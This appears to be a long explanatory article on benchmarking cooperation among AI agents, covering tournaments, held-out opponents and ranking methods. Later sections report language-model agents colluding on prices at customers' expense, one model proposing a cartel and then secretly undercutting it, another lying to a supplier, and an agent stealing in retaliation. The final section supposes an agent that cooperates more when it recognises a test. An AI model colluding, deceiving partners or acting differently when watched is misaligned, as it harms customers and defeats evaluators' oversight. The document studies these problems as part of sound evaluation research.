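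*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, reprints the results of the league without noise, in which they had entered rival programs. Southampton programs came first, second and third of 223, and the winner scored 117,057 points. The best program from outside Southampton was grim trigger, with 100,611. Grim trigger suited this pool because it loses almost no points to an opponent that will never cooperate. Slany and Kienreich's own entry, a more forgiving version of tit for tat, lost points by trying to restore cooperation with such opponents.

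Accounts differ on how many programs Southampton entered. A news report from the time, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives 60. Rogers and colleagues, who were on the Southampton team, describe four teams of 28. Slany and Kienreich also count 112 programs, just over half of the pool. The team's own figure is more reliable, but the 112 may not all have treated outsiders equally harshly. Grim trigger would have scored only about 89,000 if all 112 had defected against it throughout and everyone else had cooperated with it.

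*Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), the university's announcement, quotes a team member as saying that the solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy". But the winning leader played tit for tat against programs outside its team. Its advantage came from its teammates, as Rogers and colleagues showed in experiments with 18 other programs and 10% noise. A leader with four helpers averaged 2.57 points a round, while an ordinary tit for tat player in the same tournament averaged 2.10. The team won 96% of these tournaments.

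The organisers limited each institution to 20 programs in 2005, but by then many more researchers were entering teams. Southampton won the noisy tournament again, and Slany and Kienreich won the noise-free one with a leader and 20 helpers. Selection doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of teams either. When Rogers and colleagues repeatedly copied high scorers into the next round of a noisy tournament, the five-program team still won 94% of the time. Its members could cooperate with one another despite mistaken moves, so even the helpers outscored most outsiders. Without noise, helpers usually do badly, and Rogers and colleagues cite earlier work in which selection moderately reduced the teams' advantage.

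A ban on teams works only if the organisers can recognise them. Slany and Kienreich argue that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding. They nearly accused an innocent entrant themselves in a 2005 league that allowed only one program per team, because two low-ranked programs kept cooperating with the winner while it defected against them. They then noticed that the same two programs treated Slany and Kienreich's own entry the same way.

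### Training against a known library

An agent can also fit its pool without help from teammates. Suppose half of the opponents always cooperate, the other half play tit for tat, and matches last ten rounds. A player defects in round one, then cooperates in round two while checking whether the opponent retaliates. If the opponent retaliates, the player cooperates from then on, and otherwise it defects. It earns 48 points against the opponents that always cooperate and 29 against tit for tat, for an average of 38.5, while tit for tat would average 30 against the same pool. If grim trigger replaces tit for tat in the pool, the same player averages 26.5 and tit for tat still averages 30.

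Automated training can find much more complicated rules of this kind. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Marc Harper and colleagues trained strategies against more than 170 opponents from the Axelrod-Python library. One type of strategy was a table with 64 entries, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and each player's last two moves. The training program started with 40 candidates, kept the ten that scored best against the library, and replaced the rest with altered versions. It repeated this for 500 generations.

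Trained strategies then took the top 11 places in a tournament of 176 strategies. The best, a lookup table, averaged 2.955 points a round, while the best strategy designed by a person, DBS, averaged 2.857. This is strong evidence that automated training can beat human designers when the opponents come from this library. Most of the training used an older version of the library that lacked DBS and several others, so some of the success carried over to new opponents. The best trained strategies had also learned sensible general behaviors, such as retaliating quickly and never defecting first.

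But the training and test pools still overlapped heavily, and Harper and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings depend on the opponents. Adding 5% noise also changed the rankings greatly, even with the same opponents. DBS came first, two strategies trained with noise came second and third, and the lookup table that had won without noise fell out of the top 15.

The trained strategies' later success in the 272-strategy tournament is also limited evidence of general skill, because the tournament pool overlapped with the training pool. A better test would be to train on some contributors' strategies and test on other contributors' strategies.

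### Opponents that a language model may have read about

Published tournaments are probably in the training data of language models, which makes famous strategies poor held-out opponents. In addition to Axelrod's papers, there is Axelrod-Python, which lists past entrants and provides rules and code for many of them. A model that recognises tit for tat in a ten-round match could recall that the best reply is to cooperate nine times and then defect. Its score would then reflect recall of the literature, and would not show how the model would handle a partner that nobody has written about.

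Researchers can look for this effect by disguising the game. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did this, cooperation among copies of the larger models fell sharply. The models may have recognised the original game, but the rescaled payoffs or the new framing could also explain the drop. A cleaner test would keep the payoffs and wording the same and compare play against a famous strategy with play against an unpublished one that is equally hard to play against.

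### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, applies the usual separation of training and test data to opponents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) builds each test scenario from two parts. The "substrate" is the physical world, including the map, objects and rules. The "background population" is a group of agents that the tested agents have never met. Developers can train on the substrate as much as they like, but only with their own agents.

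The scenarios also vary in how many of the players are tested agents. In resident mode they outnumber the background agents, and in visitor mode they are the minority. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic. The main score is the average reward of the tested agents alone, so it doesn't measure the welfare of everyone in the game. In early results, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own.

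Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe how designers make the background agents. A designer chooses a behaviour, such as cleaning a shared river only while others are cleaning it, and trains a neural network by rewarding the relevant actions. Simple scripts can combine several learned behaviours into one agent. The designer then runs 10 to 30 trial games to check that the agent behaves as intended.

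The 2023 contest used four substrates with 7 to 16 players. Teams first practised on 22 public scenarios, and the final used 51 held-out ones. Eight of the 23 finalist teams beat the best baseline from an earlier Melting Pot study. However, for ten days before the final, teams had received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and could adjust their agents in response. Each team could also enter up to three versions in the final, and only its best result counted. Separate results for the other 39 scenarios would have shown more clearly how well the agents handled unfamiliar opponents.

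The winning team used hand-written rules tailored to each substrate, which was possible because the contest held back the opponents but not the maps. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked whether the top entries had succeeded through cooperation. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these labels to estimate each entry's abilities, along with its "base chance" of doing well where an ability wasn't needed. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones appeared better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leaders gained much of their edge in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation.

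The base chances are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The model predicts a score by multiplying seven numbers, one per label, and uses the base chance for every ability the scenario doesn't require. In a scenario that requires none of them, a base chance of 0.90 gives a predicted score of 0.48, and 0.95 gives 0.70. An entry that scores well almost everywhere will therefore tend to get a high base chance, whether or not it cooperates well. The findings on reciprocity and conventions don't have this problem, but the estimates for some abilities are uncertain because few scenarios required them.

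### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2024 contest that applied the same approach to language model agents. Concordia is a text-based simulation in which agents describe their intended actions and another language model, the game master, determines what happens. The contest's five settings included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages.

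All 25 teams had to use Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, a model that was small even in 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of December 2026. The teams wrote only the surrounding code, which controlled things such as memory and prompts. They developed their agents on public scenarios for two months, and the organisers then tested the agents on held-out scenarios with new background characters. Each team could enter only one agent, and the rules banned entries that overlapped significantly, which ruled out a repeat of Southampton's approach.

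The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five did clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the teams may have fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios. Scores may also have dropped because the held-out scenarios were harder. Running the baseline on both sets of scenarios would help separate the two explanations, because nobody had tuned it to either set.

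The top five entries and the baseline then played one another, and the order changed:

| Agent | Rank in the held-out scenarios (of 26) | Rank among the final six |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 6 |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 2 | 2 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 3 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 5 |

These ranks use Elo, a rating based on who does better than whom. The agent that led against the organisers' characters came last among the finalists, below even the baseline. Three other ranking methods put it fourth of the six, but all of them agreed on the winner. Every method used the same matches, so their agreement doesn't rule out luck. Still, the teams couldn't train against either pool, so holding opponents back didn't stop the ranking from depending on which opponents were used.

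### Agents that work only with familiar partners

Agents can fail to coordinate with partners they didn't train with, even when the same outcome is best for both. Suppose two agents earn 10 points each if they choose the same one of four meeting places, and nothing otherwise. A pair that trains together will settle on one place, so every agent will get a perfect score of 10 in self-play. If each training run settles on a place at random, agents from different runs will match a quarter of the time and average 2.5 points.

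Zero-shot coordination is the ability to coordinate with independently trained partners at the first meeting. One way to achieve it is to avoid arbitrary conventions. If a fifth meeting point were worth 6 points and was the only one that stood out, agents designed to work with strangers could all choose it and score 6 with one another. But in self-play they would score lower than agents that had settled on a convention worth 10 points.

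Ad hoc teamwork is a broader problem in which an agent joins unfamiliar teammates without an agreed plan and may have to work out their roles. Leibo and colleagues included it in some team games, such as capture the flag. Melting Pot also penalises teams that rely on fixed roles, because it draws the tested players independently from the trained population. If training has produced one agent that only cleans the river and another that only harvests berries, a random pair will contain two cleaners or two harvesters half the time.

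Low cooperation with strangers can therefore come from incompatible habits as well as from selfishness. A benchmark can distinguish the two causes by including games in which all players receive the same payoff. An agent that fails in these games has a coordination problem, since it can't gain at its partners' expense.

### Where opponents can come from

Benchmark designers have several sources of opponents, and each has its own gaps:

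| Opponents | What they test well | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted probes | How an agent responds to one precise behaviour | Partners that learn, bargain or change their plans |
| Past entrants | How an agent does against many people's ideas | Newer strategies, and behaviour that the old rules discouraged |
| Deployed models | How an agent does with partners it may really meet | Later versions, and private instructions or tools that change behaviour |
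| Trained exploiters | Weaknesses that ordinary partners rarely expose | How common such attacks are, and any weakness the training didn't find |
| People | How human partners respond to the agent | Rare events, very long interactions and kinds of people who didn't take part |

Scripted probes make it easiest to find the cause of a result. In the threshold game, for instance, scripted partners showed that models kept contributing even when their contributions could not affect the outcome. But scripts are the easiest opponents to memorize if the designer publishes them.

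A trained exploiter learns to earn as much as possible against a tested agent whose rule stays fixed. Against win-stay lose-shift, for example, it would soon learn to defect constantly. Success proves that the tested agent has a weakness, but failure does not rule one out, because longer training or a different method might have worked.

People and deployed models are more like the partners an agent will meet in use, but they are harder to hold constant. A company can update its model between two tests, and a different group of volunteers may behave differently. If the pool changes along with the agent, a higher score doesn't show that the agent improved.

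Keeping opponents secret prevents developers from training against them, but the designers still decide which opponents to include and how to weight them. In the Melting Pot contest, Trivedi and colleagues deliberately made the held-out scenarios similar to the public ones in relevant ways. In Concordia, Smith and colleagues based the background characters on their own intuitions about common human behaviour, such as stubbornness or conditional cooperation, and designed most scenarios to reward cooperation. Both choices are reasonable, but as a result a held-out score mainly predicts how an agent would do against more opponents from the same designers.

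More games against the same opponents can't remove this uncertainty. Smith and colleagues give a standard error of 0.005 for the average score of 0.426, but the contest had only 14 held-out scenarios, and their average scores varied widely. If the standard deviation across scenarios were 0.2, choosing 14 different scenarios of the same kind would typically move the average by about 0.05, ten times the published standard error. Scenarios from a different group of designers could move it further. If several groups supplied opponents independently and a score were published for each group's set, readers could see how much the result depends on who designed the opponents.

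## Turning many pairings into one ranking

Most readers of a benchmark want a ranking, but a payoff table for ten agents has 100 entries. Condensing the table into a ranking always requires choosing how much each opponent counts, and different methods can produce different rankings from the same results.

### The plain average and duplicates

A plain average gives every entrant the same weight, so an agent entered twice counts twice. In the earlier example with one copy each of tit for tat, always defect and always cooperate, always defect came first. Adding two more copies of tit for tat raises its share to 60%, the mix in which always defect fell to last place. With just one extra copy, tit for tat already wins with an average of 24.75 points, ahead of always cooperate with 22.5 and always defect with 22.

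Real duplicates are harder to spot, because two agents with different names can play almost identically. A benchmark might include several versions of one model, or strategies that several teams adapted from tit for tat. In a simulation from *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), adding eight near-copies to a set of eight agents generally made the ranking of the original eight less accurate. Some of that loss may have come from having twice as many agents to compare.

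Whether copies should count depends on why they are in the pool. If half of the entrants play tit for tat because half of the agents in use do, the copies give useful information about the mix of agents in use, but not if five teams just happened to submit the same idea. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes the related point that a method that ignores copies of test tasks leaves no way to give important tasks more weight.

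### Elo and Nash averaging

Elo, the rating system used in chess, predicts that agent i will beat agent j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i))/400))

where r is an agent's rating. After each match, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and the change is larger if the result was unexpected.

Elo works poorly for the prisoner's dilemma because it uses only wins, draws and losses. Two tit for tat players who earn 30 points each have drawn, and so have two defectors who earn 10 each. Always defect beats tit for tat 14–9 and always cooperate 50–0, and both count simply as wins. Elo therefore ranks always defect first in the three-strategy example, even in the pool where it earns the fewest points. Tit for tat and always cooperate tie, since they draw with each other and both lose to always defect.

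Elo also has trouble with cycles in games that do have a winner and a loser. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the board game Go. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

Duplicate agents make cycles a bigger problem for rankings. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three get the same Elo rating. Adding a second copy of C moves B to the top, because B usually beats both copies, and A to the bottom, because A usually loses to both.

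Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to solve this problem. It starts from a table A of log-odds, in which each entry is the logarithm of an agent's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Two imaginary players then each choose a mix of agents, and each tries to choose a mix that beats the other's. The method finds a mix p* that no other mix beats on average, taking the most even one if there are several. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against that mix:

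ratings = A · p*

In the cycle, p* gives A, B and C a third each. When a second copy of C enters, the two copies split C's third, and all the ratings stay at zero.

Nash averaging has other weaknesses. Its ratings can jump when the data barely change. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, a tiny change moves one of three agents from level with the leader to a rating equivalent to losing 82% of its matches. The method also applies only to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. We could force the prisoner's dilemma into that form by using the difference between the two players' points, but p* would then consist entirely of always defect. Tit for tat would get a rating of −5 and always cooperate −50. Adding copies of an agent would not change these ratings, but they would reward beating the opponent, as a count of wins does.

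### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, rank agents by how long an evolving population would spend playing each one. The method works for games that aren't zero-sum and for more than two players. Its simplest version works much like the selection calculation for the threshold game, with α as the strength of selection. A single newcomer brings a randomly chosen agent into a population of m players who all use another, the resident. If the newcomer's payoff exceeds the resident's by Δ, it takes over with probability

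(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

or 1/m if the payoffs are equal. These probabilities determine how often the population switches from each agent to each other one, and therefore each agent's long-run share of the time, which is its score. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing.

The simple version has a serious drawback for measuring cooperation: it compares only what the newcomer and the resident earn against each other, and ignores what an agent earns against a copy of itself. When always defect plays tit for tat, always defect earns 14 points and tit for tat earns 9. The calculation leaves out the 30 points that each of two tit for tat players earns when they meet. With a large α, the population spends almost all of its time on always defect. A more general version keeps a separate population for each player's position, but it gives the same result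 here. If both populations play tit for tat, one can drift to always cooperate because the payoffs are equal, and always defect can then take over the other.

Duplicates can also change an α-Rank score. In the cycle of A, B and C, when α is large, the population spends a third of its time on each agent. If a second copy of C is added, two possible newcomers can replace A, so the population leaves A twice as quickly. A's share falls to 20%, B's rises to 40%, and each copy of C gets 20%. B again appears to be the best agent, although no agent plays differently.

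### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended protection against duplicates to games with any number of players and any payoffs. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, from a distribution that everyone knows. Before the draw, each player can either agree to use whatever strategy it receives or commit to one of its own choice. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by committing.

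The rating of a strategy is the expected change in payoff from committing to it:

rating of i = Σ σ(a) · [payoff from i against the others' strategies in a − payoff from a]

Here, a is a combination of strategies and σ(a) is the probability that the mediator draws it. Ratings are never above zero, since nobody gains by committing. Many distributions usually qualify, so the method chooses one that makes the highest rating as low as possible. It then fixes the ratings that limit this step and repeats the procedure for the rest.

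In the three-strategy example, the mediator tells both players to use tit for tat in about 40% of draws. In the other 60%, it tells one player to always defect and the other to always cooperate. A player who accepts the draws averages 27.0 points. Committing to tit for tat or to always defect earns 23.7 points, and committing to always cooperate earns 20.9. Relative to that 27.0 average, tit for tat and always defect tie at −3.3, and always cooperate gets −6.0.

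A player who commits to one strategy faces an opponent that plays tit for tat 40% of the time and each of the other two strategies 30% of the time. Tit for tat and always defect tie because they earn the same against that mix, which matches the formula for the change of lead in the earlier section. Adding copies of tit for tat doesn't change the ratings, because the copies can split its 40% share without changing anyone's expected gain.

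| Method | Order with one copy of each strategy | Order with two more copies of tit for tat | Can copies change the order in other games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Always defect, tit for tat, always cooperate | Tit for tat, always cooperate, always defect | Yes |
| Elo | Always defect, then the other two tied | Same | Yes |
| Nash averaging of point differences | Always defect, tit for tat, always cooperate | Same | No |
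| α-Rank with a large α | Always defect far ahead | Same | Yes |
| Deviation ratings | Tit for tat and always defect tied, then always cooperate | Same | No |

Deviation ratings suit cooperation games better than the other methods that ignore copies, because they use the actual payoffs. But the mix of strategies behind the ratings is calculated from the payoff table, not from an estimate of which partners the agents will meet. An operator who expects 80% of partners to reciprocate should prefer tit for tat, while one who expects mostly unconditional cooperators would earn more with always defect, and the tie doesn't help either operator choose. The guarantee that copies won't change the ratings covers only exact copies and exact mixtures of existing strategies, while two versions of a language model usually differ at least slightly.

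### Three summaries of CoopEval

CoopEval is a useful test of these methods because Tewolde and colleagues summarised the same matches in three ways. The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. None is among the strongest models as of December 2026. A plain average gives the two Gemini versions a third of the total weight.

The models played four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money while the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other player earns the lower number minus 2. If the numbers match, both earn that number.

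Each game had a basic one-round version and several versions with a mechanism that could make cooperation pay:

- **Repetition:** the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent record. An extended version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.
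- **Mediation:** the models proposed and voted on a mediator, and each player could then let the winning mediator choose its move.
- **Contracts:** the models proposed and voted on payments that depended on the players' moves. A contract took effect only if everyone accepted it.

Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, which came to more than 50,000 decisions. They then calculated each model's average score in an equal mix, its score after 1,000 steps of the replicator rule, and its rank by deviation rating. The table shows average payoffs for the whole pool, where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

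| Version | Equal mix | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Extended reputation | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Under repetition, the 0.59 and the 0.99 come from the same matches, so no model changed its play between them. The second figure is higher because selection gave more weight to the models that scored well, which mostly cooperated with one another. A reader might conclude from the first figure alone that repetition solves little more than half of the problem, or from the second alone that it solves nearly all of it. The second figure assumes that users keep switching to higher-scoring models and that no new models arrive. It also relies on the same matches to select the surviving models and to score them, so lucky results could count twice.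 Using separate matches for selection and scoring would avoid this.

The choice of summary also affected the ranks of individual models. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fifth of six by average score but tied for third by average rank on deviation ratings. The example from Tewolde and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which Qwen3-30B falls from second-best to second-worst in the public goods game with contracts, seems less typical. In their averages over the three repetitions, Qwen3-30B falls only from first place to third. Its average score in the equal mix was 1.78 with a standard error of 0.29, so its starting rank was uncertain.

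### When co-players change

Cooperation weakened sharply when the models changed partners every round. The average payoff was 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, 0.32 when they changed partners and saw each new partner's recent record, and 0.23 when they saw the extended record. It fell in all four games, and in the traveller's dilemma it dropped from 0.36 to 0.04 even with the shorter record.

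The models also seemed to place little trust in a good record. In the reputation versions, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. The repetition and reputation versions differed both in whether partners changed and in the history the models saw, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Still, the drop in cooperation is a good reason not to assume that an agent that cooperates with a regular partner will also cooperate with strangers.

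The reputation results have no score after selection and no deviation rating because the researchers couldn't build a sensible payoff table for them. When partners keep changing, what one model earns against another depends on whom each has already played.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the number of past rounds shown and the chance of another round, but only in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns 2 points a round and mutual defection earns 1. Under repetition, the pool's average was much more stable than the ranking. The average stayed between 1.77 and 1.86 points a round in all five settings, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score in one setting, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning in another, and GPT-5.2 in the other three. The leads were often small compared with the standard errors.

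Under reputation, the models tended to cooperate more when they saw less history or when another round was less likely. The second result is surprising, because a lower chance of future rounds should give them less reason to protect a reputation. The pattern wasn't completely steady, though. With the extended record, the average fell from 1.47 points at a 70% chance of another round to 1.36 at 80%, then rose to 1.41 at 90%.

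### How much of a ranking is luck

Benchmarks often report thousands of moves, but moves within a match depend on one another. Suppose two agents play 100 matches of ten rounds, and both cooperate in every round of 50 matches and defect in every round of the other 50. Treating one agent's 1,000 moves as independent gives its 50% cooperation rate a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. But only the 100 matches are independent, so the correct standard error is 5 points. The usual remedy is to resample whole matches, or whole simulations if agents can influence one another across matches.

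Resampling matches still treats the opponents as fixed. In the three-strategy example without mistakes, every repeat of a match gives the same score, so resampling would give a standard error of zero. A reader might take the lead of "always defect" as certain, although adding one more copy of "tit for tat" to the pool would overturn it.

An evaluator can include this uncertainty by resampling the opponents too. Drawing three opponents with replacement from the three strategies gives 27 equally likely ordered draws. Always defect leads in 17 of them, and tit for tat leads in the other 10, sometimes tied with always cooperate. This reflects the uncertainty much better than a standard error of zero, although three opponents are too few for a reliable estimate. If several opponents come from the same company or share a design, the evaluator should resample them as a group, because they are likely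 to behave alike.

The games are also a sample. CoopEval's average of 0.59 under repetition combines 0.89 in the trust game, 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.36 in the traveller's dilemma and 0.33 in the public goods game. The published standard error of 0.14 reflects the spread among these four results. If we treated the games as a random sample of social dilemmas, a 95% interval for the average would run from about 0.14 to slightly above 1. For the prisoner's dilemma alone, the standard error over the three repetitions was only 0.03, so running more matches of the same games would barely narrow the interval. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that three repetitions may be too few to establish a result for any single combination, and rely on the aggregated results instead.

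The difference between two agents' scores can be more certain than either score. If both agents face the same opponents, an unusually hostile opponent lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels when we compare them. The evaluator should therefore calculate the difference against each opponent before averaging. Reporting how often each agent comes first across the resampled results also helps. Tit for tat's 63% share of wins in the reruns of Axelrod's second tournament is much more informative than its first place in 1980, though those reruns kept the opponents fixed.

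Ranking methods can magnify small errors in the payoff table. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) examines α-Rank, with both finite and infinite α, when the payoffs must be estimated from a limited number of matches. At infinite α, only the sign of a payoff difference matters, so a lead of 0.01 points has the same effect as a lead of 10, and one lucky match can reverse a close comparison.

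### One number or the whole table

A single number helps people who must choose one agent and need some way to weigh its results. A fixed formula also stops a company from choosing whichever weighting makes its own model look best. With 25 models, a two-player benchmark has 325 pairings, including each model paired with a copy of itself, and few readers will study them all. Calculating the number the same way every year also makes progress easier to follow.

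But developers may train models to raise their score. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated this with invented models that had several skills and were tested on a fixed set of prompts. When each new model was chosen for having the highest Elo rating, the models increasingly specialised in the skills that the prompts tested most. A cooperation benchmark with too many opponents of one kind could have the same effect.

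Ignoring duplicates would reduce this incentive but might not increase cooperation. Marris and colleagues repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter of a population of game-playing programs. In a game that wasn't zero-sum, the population moved closer to equilibrium when programs were rated by deviation rating, but not when they were rated by plain average. Average payoffs fell by about the same amount under both methods, so a developer who wants to raise welfare must measure it separately.

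The payoff table lets readers choose their own mix of partners. A company that expects a fifth of its agent's partners to be exploitative can weight the entries accordingly and recalculate the score. The benchmark has already produced the data, so publishing the table takes almost no extra work. That makes a strong case for publishing it, even when a benchmark also reports a single number. Tewolde and colleagues published the payoffs for every pairing or group.

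A complete table becomes impractical for larger groups. CoopEval's three-player game had 56 possible groups of its six models, but 25 models in groups of six would give 593,775. Evaluators would have to test a sample of groups and publish who was in each one. They should also publish the individual match records where possible, because readers can't resample the matches from a table of averages to check how much of the ranking was luck.

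## When cooperating is not behaving responsibly

Even a full payoff table for a well-chosen pool shows only how the players affect one another. An agent can cooperate with all of them and still harm people outside the game, waste resources or reward an exploiter. It may also cooperate only while it thinks someone is testing it.

### Harm to people outside the game

Sellers who all keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), language models set prices for four sellers with a cost of 1 per unit. Competition would bring the price down to 1.33, while a single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05. If all four charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 a period. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each. By the same formula, all four would earn 0.12 each at 1.50, and a seller that stayed at 2.05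 while the others charged 1.50 would earn 0.04.

With just those two prices, the market is a four-player prisoner's dilemma in which the high price is the cooperative move. If all four sellers cooperate, together they earn 0.32 more than they would at 1.50, and their customers lose 0.49. A benchmark that counted only the players' payoffs would score this outcome as a complete success.

Language models can arrive at such prices without being told to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, prompting each to maximise its own long-run profit. The agents couldn't exchange messages. Prices settled above the competitive level of 1.47 and sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79.

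Reciprocity probably helped keep these prices up. The GPT-4 agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, and they warned against starting a price war in some of their written plans. Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's plan with such a warning, which raised its price by an average of 0.039. Replacing the plan with one about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the prices moved in opposite directions.

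Lee's experiment shows how much the harm depends on the pool. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash, all cheap models with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. On both scales in the table, 0 and 1 mark competition and monopoly, but in opposite directions:

| Sellers | Sellers' profit (competition 0, monopoly 1) | Customers' surplus (monopoly 0, competition 1) |
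|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Claude's customers did about as badly as under a monopoly when the other two sellers were Gemini, and much better when the other two were DeepSeek. An uncooperative model isn't necessarily better for customers. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's test, and in Lee's market its sellers earned less than they would have under competition. Their customers still did worse than under a monopoly, because prices drifted up to an average of 2.62.

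Agents that can exchange messages can also form explicit cartels. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs a simulation in which models manage competing vending machines for a year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test of this kind in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

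GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the cartel and then deceived its partners. A benchmark that counted kept promises as cooperation would penalize it and reward any seller that kept overcharging customers as agreed, though neither behavior is responsible. The responsible choice was to refuse the agreement, but a benchmark that records only "cooperate" or "defect" cannot show that.

A refusal to collude is informative because it shows that an agent had the opportunity. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The two models faced different rivals, so a count of cartels alone could partly reflect which rivals proposed them. In an earlier contest, described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*,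 Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion. An agent that joins cartels but never starts them would show no collusion in a pool where no rival starts one.

Opus 5.5 refused to collude, but it lied to a supplier in one game. It was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs also found that Opus 5.5 refused refunds to customers.

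### Cooperation that benefits nobody

In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller ended at 3.00, the same price they had all opened at. In their notes, the sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. By Lee's demand formula, only about 7% of potential customers buy anything at that price, compared with 98% at the competitive price. Each seller earned less than half what it would have earned under competition.

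Both sellers and customers would have gained from lower prices. Lee hadn't told the models how demand depended on price, so they may have lacked the information to work out how much they were losing. A benchmark that counted matching high prices as cooperation would still give these markets the top score, just as a count of contributions would credit Grok 4.20 for paying into a fund that had already reached its target.

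### When defecting is the better response

Suppose that 80% of a pool plays tit for tat and 20% always defects, with ten-round matches and the usual payoffs. An agent that always cooperates has a cooperation rate of 100%, and one that plays tit for tat has a rate of 82%. The whole difference comes from matches with defectors, where tit for tat stops cooperating after one round. The agent with the lower rate is therefore better at telling cooperators from defectors. It also protects others if users copy high-scoring agents, because defectors score less against it and so fewer users copy them.

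But retaliation can go too far. Grim trigger, which never cooperates again after its partner defects, has the same 82% rate in this pool. In Emergence World, the Claude agent Kade broke the town's rules by stealing in response to arson. To judge an agent's defections, a reader needs to know what came before each one, how severe the response was and whether the agent cooperated again once its partner did.

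### When an agent recognises the test

An agent may cooperate because it has worked out that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests and cooperates in 95% of its moves in those tests, but in only 50% of its moves when it takes the situation to be real. Its measured cooperation rate will be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, but its rate in real use will be 50%.

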